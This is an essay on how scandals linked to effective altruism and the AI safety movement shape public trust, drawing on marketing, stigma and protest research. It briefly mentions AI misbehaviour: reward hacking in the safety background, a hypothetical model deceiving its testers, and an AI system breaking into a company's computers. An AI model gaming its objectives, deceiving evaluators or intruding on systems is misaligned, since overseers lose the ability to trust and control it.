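# How scandals tied to a movement change public trust in AI risk concerns

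## Who warns about AI risk, and which scandals are attached to them

The AI risk movement is a loose set of researchers, funders, campaigners and organisations that warn of catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. It has no single leader and no membership. Many of the people in it came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and community that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time the most famous effective altruist and is now in prison for fraud. Later scandals include allegations of sexual harassment within EA and, since late 2025, threats and an attack that police or colleagues have tied to people who fear AI. These scandals might make the public less worried about AI, or they might only lower its opinion of the people who warn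 about it.

### Researchers, companies, funders and protesters

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety, the research field that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their concern into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside academia.

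The rationalist community is part of that world. It grew up around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong, and prizes careful reasoning. *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA community's own discussion site, the EA Forum, describes a large and continuing overlap between rationalists and effective altruists. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares long regarded persuading the general public as a distraction, but they have since changed course. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that Soares toured with a book for general readers and spoke at a street protest in San Francisco in March 2026.

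Many effective altruists work at the AI companies they warn about. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed that AI could do great good and that somebody had to keep it under control. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, compared this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

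Most of the philanthropic money comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership with the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit*, EA money and organising helped establish or support METR and the Center for AI Safety, which issued a well-known statement on AI risk in May 2023. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site that covers the movement closely.

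The protest groups are newer and poorer. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* sets out who is who:

- PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems and holds small protests outside AI companies. PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership.
- Stop AI dates from 2024. By PauseAI's account, its founders set it up because PauseAI would not let them break the law. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.
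- ControlAI holds no demonstrations. It lobbies and advertises, and has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

These groups openly dislike much of the rest of the movement. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed onto the stage at an EA conference and called the chair of the trust that helps govern Anthropic a murderer. ControlAI's published plan includes more than 500 words criticizing Open Philanthropy. Émile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, has called EA "sort of a cult". The movement's essayists have similar disputes. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA has grown too close to the AI companies and that others should lead.

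*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes the best case that at least the core of the movement is unified. It examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concludes that several overlapping communities have merged into one, with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. None of these activities belongs mainly to the protest groups, so the finding is compatible with the quarrels within the movement. There is a fairly coherent core of researchers and funders, surrounded by campaigners who share their fear but reject much of their strategy. The paper also distinguishes a rival camp, usually called AI ethics, which concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause and often opposes the safety community.

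Outsiders seldom make such fine distinctions. The essayist Venkatesh Rao has been a neighbour of the rationalists online for nearly twenty years and has friends among them, yet in *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) he uses the single label "EA formation" for the entire landscape. Casual newspaper readers, who know these groups less well, are unlikely to separate them more carefully.

### Effective altruism and how AI became one of its causes

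The official introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes effective altruism (EA) as both a research field that looks for the world's most pressing problems and their best solutions, and a practical movement that acts on the findings. Its philosophical root is a 1972 essay by Peter Singer, who argued that most people would ruin a good suit to save a drowning child, so they should also give up luxuries to save distant children from poverty and disease. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement got its name two years later, when 17 people voted to call a new umbrella organisation the "Centre for Effective Altruism", a name they had not meant for public use.

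Early effective altruists mostly gave to global health, with mosquito nets as the standard example. Their concern about AI grew out of Bostrom's 2003 argument that the future could hold enormously many lives, so anything affecting whether those lives come to exist matters enormously. People who give great weight to this argument are called longtermists. Effective altruists also favour problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and in the early 2010s few people were working on AI catastrophe. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many of them to take the risk seriously. At about the same time, Open Philanthropy began funding work on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future), and in 2017 it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

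How easily a scandal in EA reaches AI safety depends partly on how much of EA is now devoted to AI, which is disputed. Among about 1,850 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, some 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. AI risks and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings had risen steadily since the survey first included them. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more money than AI, as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported in November. More than 60% of EA-linked grant money from 2012 to 2023 did go to global health and development. But Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly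 Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants as going to long-term and existential risk, against about $150 million for global health. Jacobin is hostile to EA, but the funder's own totals for AI and biosecurity that year, $416 million together, are not far off. Robinson's claim therefore holds for EA's history as a whole, but by 2025 it was no longer true of EA's dominant grant-maker.

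EA is also small, with between 4,700 and 10,000 people according to one 2019 estimate. The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps no register of affiliated organisations, and there is no formal process for joining. Nobody can be expelled either, which is a problem when someone associated with EA does something terrible.

### Three kinds of damaging association

The largest scandal concerns the funder Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Earlier that year, FTX's charitable arm had opened the Future Fund, which made grants to many organisations and projects in EA and longtermism, including AI safety. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and an appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that he is serving 25 years and had applied for a presidential pardon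 that same week. The association was still causing trouble in September 2026, when Manifund, a small EA-linked funder, announced that it had hired his former colleague Caroline Ellison, who had also served a prison sentence.

Scandals over misconduct or offensive conduct inside the community differ in that they have no single villain and people agree less on the facts. The main example is TIME magazine's February 2023 exposé of alleged sexual harassment and abuse among effective altruists.

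Other scandals involve violence or disruption by people who cite AI risk. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over fears about a man linked to Stop AI. The group itself had reported him to the authorities. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement over his words alone, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race.

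These cases differ in how closely the people involved were tied to the movement. Bankman-Fried was a respected member of the EA community and funded part of its work, while anyone can post in a public chat forum. The cases also differ in what they seem to reveal. Fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange casts doubt on the judgement of the people who took the money and praised the donor, but has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Harassment casts doubt on how a community treats its own members. Violence has the weakest personal tie to the movement but the most direct connection to its central claim. Critics can use it against the warning itself, because a person who really believes that a company is about to kill everyone has an obvious, if bad, argument for stopping it by force.

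### Four outcomes that move separately

"Damage to the movement" can mean at least four things. Issue concern is how worried a person is about AI risk, whoever raises it. Messenger trust is how much that person believes the people who raise it. Opinion of the movement is whether the person likes or dislikes the movement, or EA, as a group. Policy support is whether the person wants governments to act, for example by requiring safety tests or ordering a pause.

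Suppose a woman reads on Monday that a big donor to AI safety groups stole his customers' money, and on Tuesday that an AI system has broken into a company's computers. By Wednesday, she is more worried about AI and wants a law to regulate it, but she trusts the donor's associates less. A survey that day could accurately report either that her trust in AI safety advocates had fallen or that her worry about AI had risen, depending on which question it included.

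Something like this may have happened on a larger scale in September 2026, when Trump administration officials attacked EA by name. Forlini cites a Politico poll from that period in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown during the attacks, but gives no earlier result for the same question to confirm it. Still, the 63% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that discrediting EA also makes people less afraid of AI.

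Support for AI regulation can also be independent of trust in the movement. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. People who want AI regulated because they worry about jobs or their children don't need to trust longtermists, so a scandal among longtermists gives them no reason to change their minds. Distrust can also have causes other than scandal. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, has argued that the safety community's fondness for fundraising and back-room deals makes its stated motives hard for outsiders to believe. Any estimate of how much FTX damaged trust in the movement has to exclude the distrust that already existed.

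### From hearing of a scandal to acting on it

A scandal changes things outside the courtroom only if people hear of it, connect it to the movement, draw a conclusion about the movement's members or claims, and act on that conclusion, for instance by withholding a donation or a vote. Fewer people remain at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that half the public hears of a fraud, a fifth of those connect it to AI safety, half of those think worse of AI safety as a result, and a tenth of those act on it. That is five people in a thousand. A famous scandal can therefore have almost no effect on mass opinion. The share is larger in a small circle where everyone has heard the news and knows the connection, and the effect is more important if one of the five is a senator or a large donor.

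Different kinds of evidence cover different steps. Opinion surveys from after the FTX collapse are most useful for learning whether people heard the news and made the connection, provided the surveys test whether respondents can explain what EA is, not just whether they say they have heard of it. Psychological experiments on blame by association, and on radical activists beside moderate ones, test what people conclude. Because the experimenter supplies both the news and the connection, the results show how people judge once they have made the link, but not how many ever make it. The conclusion can even be favourable, since a moderate group may look more reasonable beside an extreme one.

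Evidence about actions comes from histories of older movements and from records of bills, grants and broken alliances, where it is much harder to tell which of many causes was responsible. Attacks by political opponents affect the step at which people connect a scandal to the movement. For example, a speech that ties AI safety to Bankman-Fried presents the connection to listeners who would not have made it themselves. An organisation can try to break that connection with a disavowal, a public statement that it rejects the offender.

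The Manifund affair went through all four steps in under two weeks. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced the hire on 11 September. Ellison had already worked there for two months under the pseudonym "Carol". That evening a commenter, Cate Hall, predicted harm to "all sorts of EA orgs that will take collateral damage". The next day Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote that this might be the end of it. On 23 September, *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) reported that Robinson had since said the Centre for Effective Altruism would give Manifund no platform, such as a recruiting booth at its events, for the foreseeable future. Everyone involved knew who Ellison was, so the first two steps took no time. The penalty fell on Manifund, which had made the decision, so it was ordinary blame. Hall's collateral damage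 to organisations that had no say in the decision was still only a prediction. In November, though, Jacobin put a photograph of Ellison at the top of its article on EA's spending, and many of the article's readers had probably never heard of Manifund.

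## How blame passes from one member to a whole group

The collateral damage that Cate Hall predicted for EA organisations would be a case of stigma by association, in which people lose standing because they are linked to a discredited person or group, even though they did nothing wrong themselves. The sociologist Erving Goffman called this "courtesy stigma" in *Stigma* (1963). He noticed that people avoid the wife of a mental patient or the daughter of a convict because outsiders treat the two relatives as in some respects one person. A stigmatised group also often treats its sympathisers as courtesy members, and outsiders then hold that membership against them.

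Courtesy stigma can break up an alliance even if nobody in it thinks less of the stigmatized partner. Suppose a foundation officer is sure that a charity knew nothing about its donor's fraud. She may still reject the charity's next application because she expects her board to object, and the board may object only because it expects bad press. Goffman observed that the spread of stigma gives people a reason to avoid or end relationships with those who are stigmatized.

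Goffman had personal ties in mind, but scandal spillover, the spread of damage from the guilty party to others, can also happen between parties that are similar but have no ties. In 2009, salmonella at a single supplier, the Peanut Corporation of America, led to 714 reported illnesses and nine deaths, and more than 200 companies recalled products. Sales of jarred peanut butter also fell, although the jars were neither contaminated nor recalled (Arway, 2019, *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*). An AI safety group could lose trust because it took a grant from FTX's charitable arm or because it sounds like groups that did.

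### The conditions for spillover

Marketing researchers usually explain spillover with a framework that Feldman and Lynch published in 1988. News about brand A changes someone's opinion of brand B only if the news brings B to mind and the person thinks A's behaviour is informative about B. A shopper who reads about tainted beef at one hamburger chain may well think of another and reasonably wonder where it buys its beef. The same shopper has less reason to worry about an ice cream chain.

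A scandal is most likely to spread when the guilty party is typical of its category and others in the category could share the fault. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments that tested such conditions. In a test with food brands, according to Arway, participants' beliefs about a whole product category got worse when the brand in the scandal was typical of it. In another test, about a pollution scandal at Nike, participants judged Reebok less likely to be involved in a similar scandal if the researchers had prompted them to think about how the two brands differ.

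Car recalls show similar patterns outside the laboratory. According to the American Marketing Association's *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press* (2017), a 1% rise in online complaints about one model costs a rival model about $3.8 million a month in sales. The damage is most likely when the brand in trouble dominates the market, or when the two cars come from the same country or share a brand name. A shared country is weak evidence that two cars have the same faulty part, but drivers seem to rely on it anyway, perhaps because it is what they know about both.

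The effect of a scandal also depends on how much the audience already knows about the group. Suppose that two people each believe that one in ten AI safety organisations is badly run. One has read about ten organisations, and the other has worked with a hundred. Both then hear about one more, which is badly run. The reader's estimate rises from 1 in 10 to 2 in 11, or about 18%. The insider's rises from 10 in 100 to 11 in 101, or just under 11%, so the reader's estimate moves about nine times as far. Both calculations assume that the new case was drawn at random from all organisations. It seldom is, because newspapers report on organisations that collapse and ignore the well-run ones. Even the reader's estimate should therefore rise by less than eight points.

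These conditions are harder to apply to Sam Bankman-Fried than to a product such as a hamburger. He was an unusual effective altruist, since hardly any others ran a cryptocurrency exchange, but he seemed typical to people who knew of no others. Whether other people or groups could share his fault depends on how one describes it, so people who argue about what he did wrong are partly arguing about who else should be blamed. If the fault was taking customers' deposits, a research institute with no customers can't commit it, but if it was a belief that good ends justify breaking rules, anyone with a similar philosophy is open to suspicion.

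Roehm and Tybout also tested what an innocent competitor should say. A denial helped if the scandal had already spread to the competitor, but it "will boomerang if no spillover has occurred", as Arway quotes the paper. This is probably because a denial makes people think of the speaker and the accusation together. If Reebok denies polluting rivers, people who had never wondered whether it does now have a reason to. The American Marketing Association's article similarly warns guilty companies that advertisements apologising for a recall may only draw more attention to it.

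The wording of a denial also affects spillover. In three experiments, Yu's *Alleviating Negative Spillover of a Brand-Harm Crisis* compared "sensegiving" denials, which offer the audience an interpretation of events, with "sensehiding" denials, which withhold one. Sensegiving denials reduced spillover more, especially when the two brands were closely related. Better wording doesn't solve the problem of timing, because a denial from an AI safety group might reassure EA insiders, who already know about the connection, but also reveal it to a journalist who didn't.

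### Savers and film studios that punished the innocent

Participants in an experiment lose nothing by thinking badly of Reebok. The cases of a Swedish savings company and the Hollywood blacklist are better evidence of how people behave, because money and jobs were at stake.

In 2003 a scandal broke at Skandia, a large Swedish insurance and savings company, over executives' bonuses and their use of company flats. Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve found in *Undeserved Loss* (2009) that customers withdrew money from Skandia and also from fund companies that had done nothing wrong. Greve, in *The Skandia Scandal*, reports that each press mention of the affair led to further withdrawals from Skandia itself, which took three years to recover. He suggests that this happened either because more people learned of the affair or because more people ran out of patience. In either case, repeated coverage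 of a scandal keeps doing damage even if no new facts emerge.

Beliefs would probably change less than the Skandia result suggests. Moving savings between funds is easy, so savers need only a slight doubt to do it. A small donor can switch charities just as easily. Someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years, or a legislator who has put her name to a bill, has much more to lose by walking away and would presumably need a stronger reason.

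The best evidence that a single tie can be enough to spread blame comes from Hollywood. In the early 1950s the film industry blacklisted about 300 actors, writers and others whom it suspected of communism. *Stained Red* (Pontikes, Negro and Rao, 2010) tracked artists' employment in feature films from 1945 to 1960 and looked at those who had worked with someone before that person was blacklisted. Having just one such colleague hurt an artist's job prospects, even though an artist who took a job in 1946 could not have known that a colleague would be blacklisted years later.

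The effects were not small. An artist's chances of finding work fell by 13%, according to Stanford GSB's *Hollywood's "Red Scare" Spread Stigma by Association* (2010), and an actor's fell by 20% if the tainted colleague was a writer. Success gave uneven protection:

| Artists with a colleague who was later on the blacklist | Fall in chances of work |
|---|---|
| All artists | 13% |
| Actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer | 20% |
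| Artists from a top-ten box-office film | 16% |
| Similar artists from less successful films | 10% |
| Oscar winners | 9% |

People on the left may have preferred to work together, so the studios may have been reacting to the artists' own politics rather than the company they had kept. The result for writers makes this less likely. Ties between actors and writers were the more damaging kind, even though the two have different jobs and often have little to do with each other. A studio may have worried that an actor had spoken a communist's lines on screen. *Stained Red* concludes that even ties between dissimilar people did harm, and so calls the effect "stigma by mere association".

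The figures for successful artists also give only mixed support to the idea that a well-known record protects people. An Oscar seems to have helped a little, but a hit film seems to have hurt, perhaps because a studio that hired a famous face was more likely to attract a boycott. Fame gives the audience more information about a person, but it also makes that person a better target for campaigners. Both effects might apply to leading figures in AI safety.

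The blacklist is an extreme case, though, because it named people, Congress was holding hearings, and a studio risked trouble if it hired the wrong person. *McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) finds that the careers of the accused themselves suffered for a decade or more. Nobody has enforced anything like that against people who took money from FTX. The study is good evidence that innocent people can lose work through a tie they formed in good faith, but it provides little evidence about how many people in AI safety have.

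### Scandals at charities

Charities resemble the AI risk movement more closely than sneakers or films do, because they also ask for trust on behalf of a cause. In February 2018 the British press revealed that staff of the aid agency Oxfam had paid for sex in Haiti. Sight Magazine reported that a later survey of 1,000 people by the consultancy nfpSynergy found 54% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in charities, down from 60% the previous November. If the November survey was the same size, the true fall could be anywhere from about two to ten points, given sampling error.

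The loss of trust was mostly confined to aid and development agencies, which earlier controversies had already hurt. Other kinds of charity were not affected. British donors evidently judged aid agencies as a group, rather than Oxfam alone or charities in general. This is what we would expect from the brand experiments, since a hospice or an animal shelter has no staff in disaster zones and so can't easily share Oxfam's fault.

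Another poll from the same months looks far worse. Nearly half of Britons told the Charity Commission, the regulator, that their trust in charities had fallen, compared with a third in 2016 and less than a fifth in 2014, according to a separate report in Sight Magazine. But asking people during a scandal whether they have lost trust encourages them to say yes. nfpSynergy used a better measure, asking the same question about confidence before and after the scandal, and found a much smaller change. No single scandal can explain the whole decline, either. The share of people reporting a loss of trust had been rising since 2014, well before the Oxfam story. When the share who consider charities trustworthy later fell below 50% for the first time, The Week's *Donations fall as scandal-hit charities lose public trust* quoted the Guardian's list of earlier troubles, which included the Kids Company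 affair and controversial fundraising techniques as well as sexual abuse.

Donations seem to follow a similar pattern. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Anger at Sexual Harassment Hurts Charities Even Where Abuse Didn't Happen* describes a survey of more than 3,100 people in the United States and Canada. Among donors who had reduced or stopped their gifts to a charity after learning of a harassment allegation, nearly 39% said they had also withheld a planned gift from another charity with a similar mission and a better reputation. The share of all donors is much smaller, and the figure relies on people's own accounts of why they didn't give. Still, these donors directly reported spillover onto charities that no one had accused of anything. Save the Children UK's expected loss of £67 million in 2018 doesn't show this kind of spillover, because it followed claims about the charity's own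 staff.

All this evidence comes from polls, so it can't rule out other causes as an experiment could. It suggests that a scandal among effective altruists would mostly hurt organisations that the public puts in the same category. It would probably do less harm to a parents' group that campaigns against chatbots for children, which is about as loosely connected to AI safety as the hospice is to Oxfam.

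### When a scandal helps the neighbours

A scandal can also improve the standing of similar groups, which look better by comparison. This is called the contrast effect. In January 2017, when New York taxi drivers went on strike over President Trump's travel ban, Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing at JFK airport. Many customers took this as an attempt to undermine the strike, deleted the app and moved to Lyft, which promised $1 million to the American Civil Liberties Union over four years. Similarity alone should have made Lyft suffer too, since the two companies offer almost the same service, but the offence was Uber's own choice, and Lyft quickly and publicly made a different one.

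Something similar happened after the 2015 *E. coli* outbreak at Chipotle, the American burrito chain. The failure came from practices that set Chipotle apart from its competitors, and only the most similar competitors, Mexican restaurants close to a Chipotle, gained in reputation. The gain lasted only as long as people had the outbreak in mind.

Similarity mostly affects how much a scandal matters to a bystander, since people have to think of the bystander alongside the offender before they can lump them together or compare them. Whether the bystander gains or loses depends more on what people think caused the fault. Bystanders lose if people blame something the whole category does, but may gain if people blame something peculiar to the offender. Nationality can also define the group. American consumers who learn of a moral failure at a Japanese or German brand become less inclined to buy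 other brands from that country and more inclined to buy American ones.

A scandal's effect on opinion also depends on whether a pollster asks about a whole group or one member. When people are asked about politicians in general, they think of a crooked senator, among others, and rate politicians lower. But they may rate a particular honest senator higher because they compare her with the crooked one. By the same logic, a scandal could lower the public's opinion of effective altruism as a whole while raising its opinion of one careful AI safety institute. Researchers have tested for the same kind of contrast within movements in experiments on radical activists and their moderate allies.

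For FTX, the effect therefore depends heavily on how people explain the fraud. People who blame the cryptocurrency business have no reason to group a university laboratory with Bankman-Fried, and may even be impressed by its ordinary finances, but those who blame the moral philosophy he shared with many AI safety researchers will see the laboratory as part of the same problem. Contrast also requires the audience to know enough about both parties to tell them apart. Because this movement is so little known, spillover is probably more common than contrast among people who make any connection.

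### When the messenger's disgrace counts against the message

Audiences can conclude from a scandal that the people involved are untrustworthy, or that what those people say is false. The Catholic Church's sexual abuse scandals produced both reactions. *Organizational Wrongdoing as the "Foundational" Grand Challenge* recounts that some members who left the Church gave up religion altogether, while others joined more extreme congregations. The second group had lost faith in the institution but, if anything, believed its central message more fervently than before.

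Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is the genetic fallacy. If a thief says that a bridge is out, his record doesn't change whether it is. But a speaker's record still matters, because most of what anyone believes comes from other people, and a listener who learns that a witness lies has reason to give the testimony less weight.

Discrediting an expert removes the support their testimony gave a claim, but it seldom provides evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance to some alarming claim about AI, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert then asserts it, and the listener thinks the expert is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If the expert turns out to be a fraud who would have said the same thing either way, the listener should go back to 10%. To go lower, she would need to think the expert is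 more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is, which is a much stronger accusation than dishonesty.

How much a scandal weakens a claim depends on the evidence for it. Suppose an employee says that she watched an unreleased model deceive its testers, and nobody else was in the room. If she later turns out to have invented something else, her listeners lose most of their reason to believe her. But if a researcher publishes a reward hacking experiment with its code, others can run it themselves. If he has committed fraud, they have good reason to run it carefully, but once an unconnected laboratory gets the same result, his character hardly matters. Climategate, in which hackers released climate scientists' emails in 2009, was similar to the second case because other groups had compiled their own temperature records.

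Shared incentives can spread a justified loss of trust to people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, and the support of each of four experts would double those odds. If the experts reached their views independently, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If all four are repeating what one donor wanted to hear, they count as one expert, and the odds rise only to 2 to 9, or 18%. A scandal that exposed such an arrangement would be a good reason to discount all four, including the three who had never met the culprit. This argument deserves serious attention in AI safety, where one funder supplies most of the philanthropic money. But sharing a funder is weaker evidence that experts' views aren't independent than repeating the same script would be. People who were already worried about AI may have sought out the funder because of that worry, and the researchers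 who joined AI companies have strong financial reasons to play down the danger.

Failed judgement is the hardest case because no experiment can yet establish the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so an estimate of 10% is largely a matter of judgement. Critics can fairly say that a community specialising in unlikely disasters failed to foresee one in its own finances. But professional investors, with their own money at stake, also trusted Bankman-Fried, so the mistake does little to distinguish effective altruists from other people. Assessing a donor's honesty also takes different skills from assessing a machine. On balance, the episode seems to be a reason to trust the community's forecasts a little less, particularly the confident ones, but almost no reason to trust its experiments less.

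Violence is even weaker evidence against the claim that AI is dangerous. Someone who attacks an executive's house because he thinks AI will kill everyone has shown that he believes it. The attack may be a reason for others to choose their words more carefully, but it doesn't make the claim any less likely to be true.

In practice, though, few members of the public and few legislators can rerun a machine-learning experiment. They have to take a specialist's word for the result, so a layperson who trusts it less after a scandal is not necessarily reasoning badly. She can ask who else has checked it. Her doubts are reasonable if the only people who have are friends of the disgraced person or depend on the same donor's money, but much less so if a government institute or a hostile academic has got the same result.

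## Experiments on radical activists and their moderate allies

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the rest. Its presence can raise or lower support for the moderates, which researchers call positive and negative radical flank effects. Haines notes in *Radical Flank Effects* that whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate outsiders find its goals, rhetoric and tactics. PauseAI, which keeps its protests legal, looks moderate beside Stop AI, whose members block doors. A legislator who has only met university researchers may find both radical.

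### How radicals can help or harm moderates

The usual argument that radical activists increase support for their moderate allies is based on contrast. A group that marches with placards looks mild next to one that throws stones. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with the marchers, and people tend to support activists they identify with. They may also assume that everyone else prefers the marchers, and go along with that view.

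In guilt by association, which is scandal spillover within a movement, observers extend their dislike of activists who throw stones to those who march, because both groups want the same thing. The same person can also see the marchers as more reasonable by contrast, so an experiment usually measures only which tendency is stronger.

Radicals get into the news more easily than marchers do, and the coverage may make people think about an issue even if they can't stand the activists. Laboratory experiments mostly don't capture this effect, because the researchers have every participant read about the protest.

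### What extreme protest does to the protesters and their cause

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments that presented participants with either moderate or extreme protests. According to the Rotman School, where Feinberg taught, the scenarios included protests at a Trump campaign event, against police violence, and for and against gun control. Participants supported a movement less when its protest was extreme, which the researchers defined as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself, and their earlier political views made little difference. Losing support for the cause is more worrying for a movement, because people could resent a blocked highway without changing their minds about animals or abortion.

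The protest tactics that attract the most attention also put people off, but most activists are apparently willing to use them anyway. Stanford GSB's *Activist's Dilemma* describes a pilot survey in which 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take part in extreme protest.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments gave moderate and extreme protests the same audience, which they don't have in real life. Suppose that a march wins over two of every hundred people who read about it, and a blockade only one. If 10,000 people read about the march and a million about the blockade, the march gains 200 supporters and the blockade gains 10,000. But a larger audience helps only if the blockade wins people over on balance. If it instead loses one reader in a hundred, the movement loses 10,000 supporters. To find out which is true, researchers have to compare people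 who read about an extreme protest with people who read about no protest.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* makes this comparison with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme protests caused larger drops. If these results hold outside the experiment, the extra attention Ozden describes would hurt public opinion on policy, though it could still help in other ways, such as by forcing politicians to take a position.

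Other researchers found no damage to the cause. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tried to change only one thing about a protest, since a march and an occupation differ in many respects, such as their legality and who is nearby. In June 2023 they gave about 1,700 people in Germany a fictional news report of a climate protest near the Transport Ministry in Berlin. The activists either stood in a park next to the ministry or blocked the adjacent street. Readers disliked the blockade, but it had no significant effect on their support for the activists' demands. A further version, in which vigilantes attacked the activists, didn't change this. The participants were volunteers, two-thirds of them men, and seem to have been fairly sympathetic, since they rated the park protest 8.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 11.

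Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which Nylund and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They asked 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in the UK to read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme tactics could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

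### When moderates gain by comparison

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments to test how radicals affect a moderate group in the same movement, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They separated radical tactics from radical demands, which usually come together in real movements.

In the animal rights experiment, 1,116 participants each read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's goal and tactics. Its goal was either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the human use of animals. Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, dousing streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence. The second group always held the same peaceful demonstrations. Another 1,656 people took part in a climate version, in which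 the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Support for the peaceful animal group averaged 5.25 out of 7 among participants who had read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among those who had read about moderate ones. For the peaceful climate group, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). Radical tactics lowered support for the animal group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the peaceful group's gain. Radical tactics made no detectable difference to participants' plans to eat less meat or, in the climate version, to their support for climate policy.

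Radical demands did even more harm to the group that made them, cutting support for the animal group from 4.46 to 2.53. But they had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders take actions more seriously than mission statements. Extreme demands may also weaken the contrast that makes moderates look better. Radical tactics raised support for the moderate climate group by about 5 points when the radicals' demands were moderate, but by under 3 points when the demands were extreme too. The corresponding gains in the animal experiment were 0.42 and 0.05. Both differences are in the same direction, but neither is statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

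Two features of the design probably favoured the moderates. First, participants read about one group straight after the other, which made the groups easy to compare. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that people who encounter the moderates much later may instead carry over their bad impression of the radicals. Second, nobody told participants that the groups were really the same, as a hostile politician might. The results also showed some guilt by association, because the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderate climate group was negative once the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about how much other people supported it.

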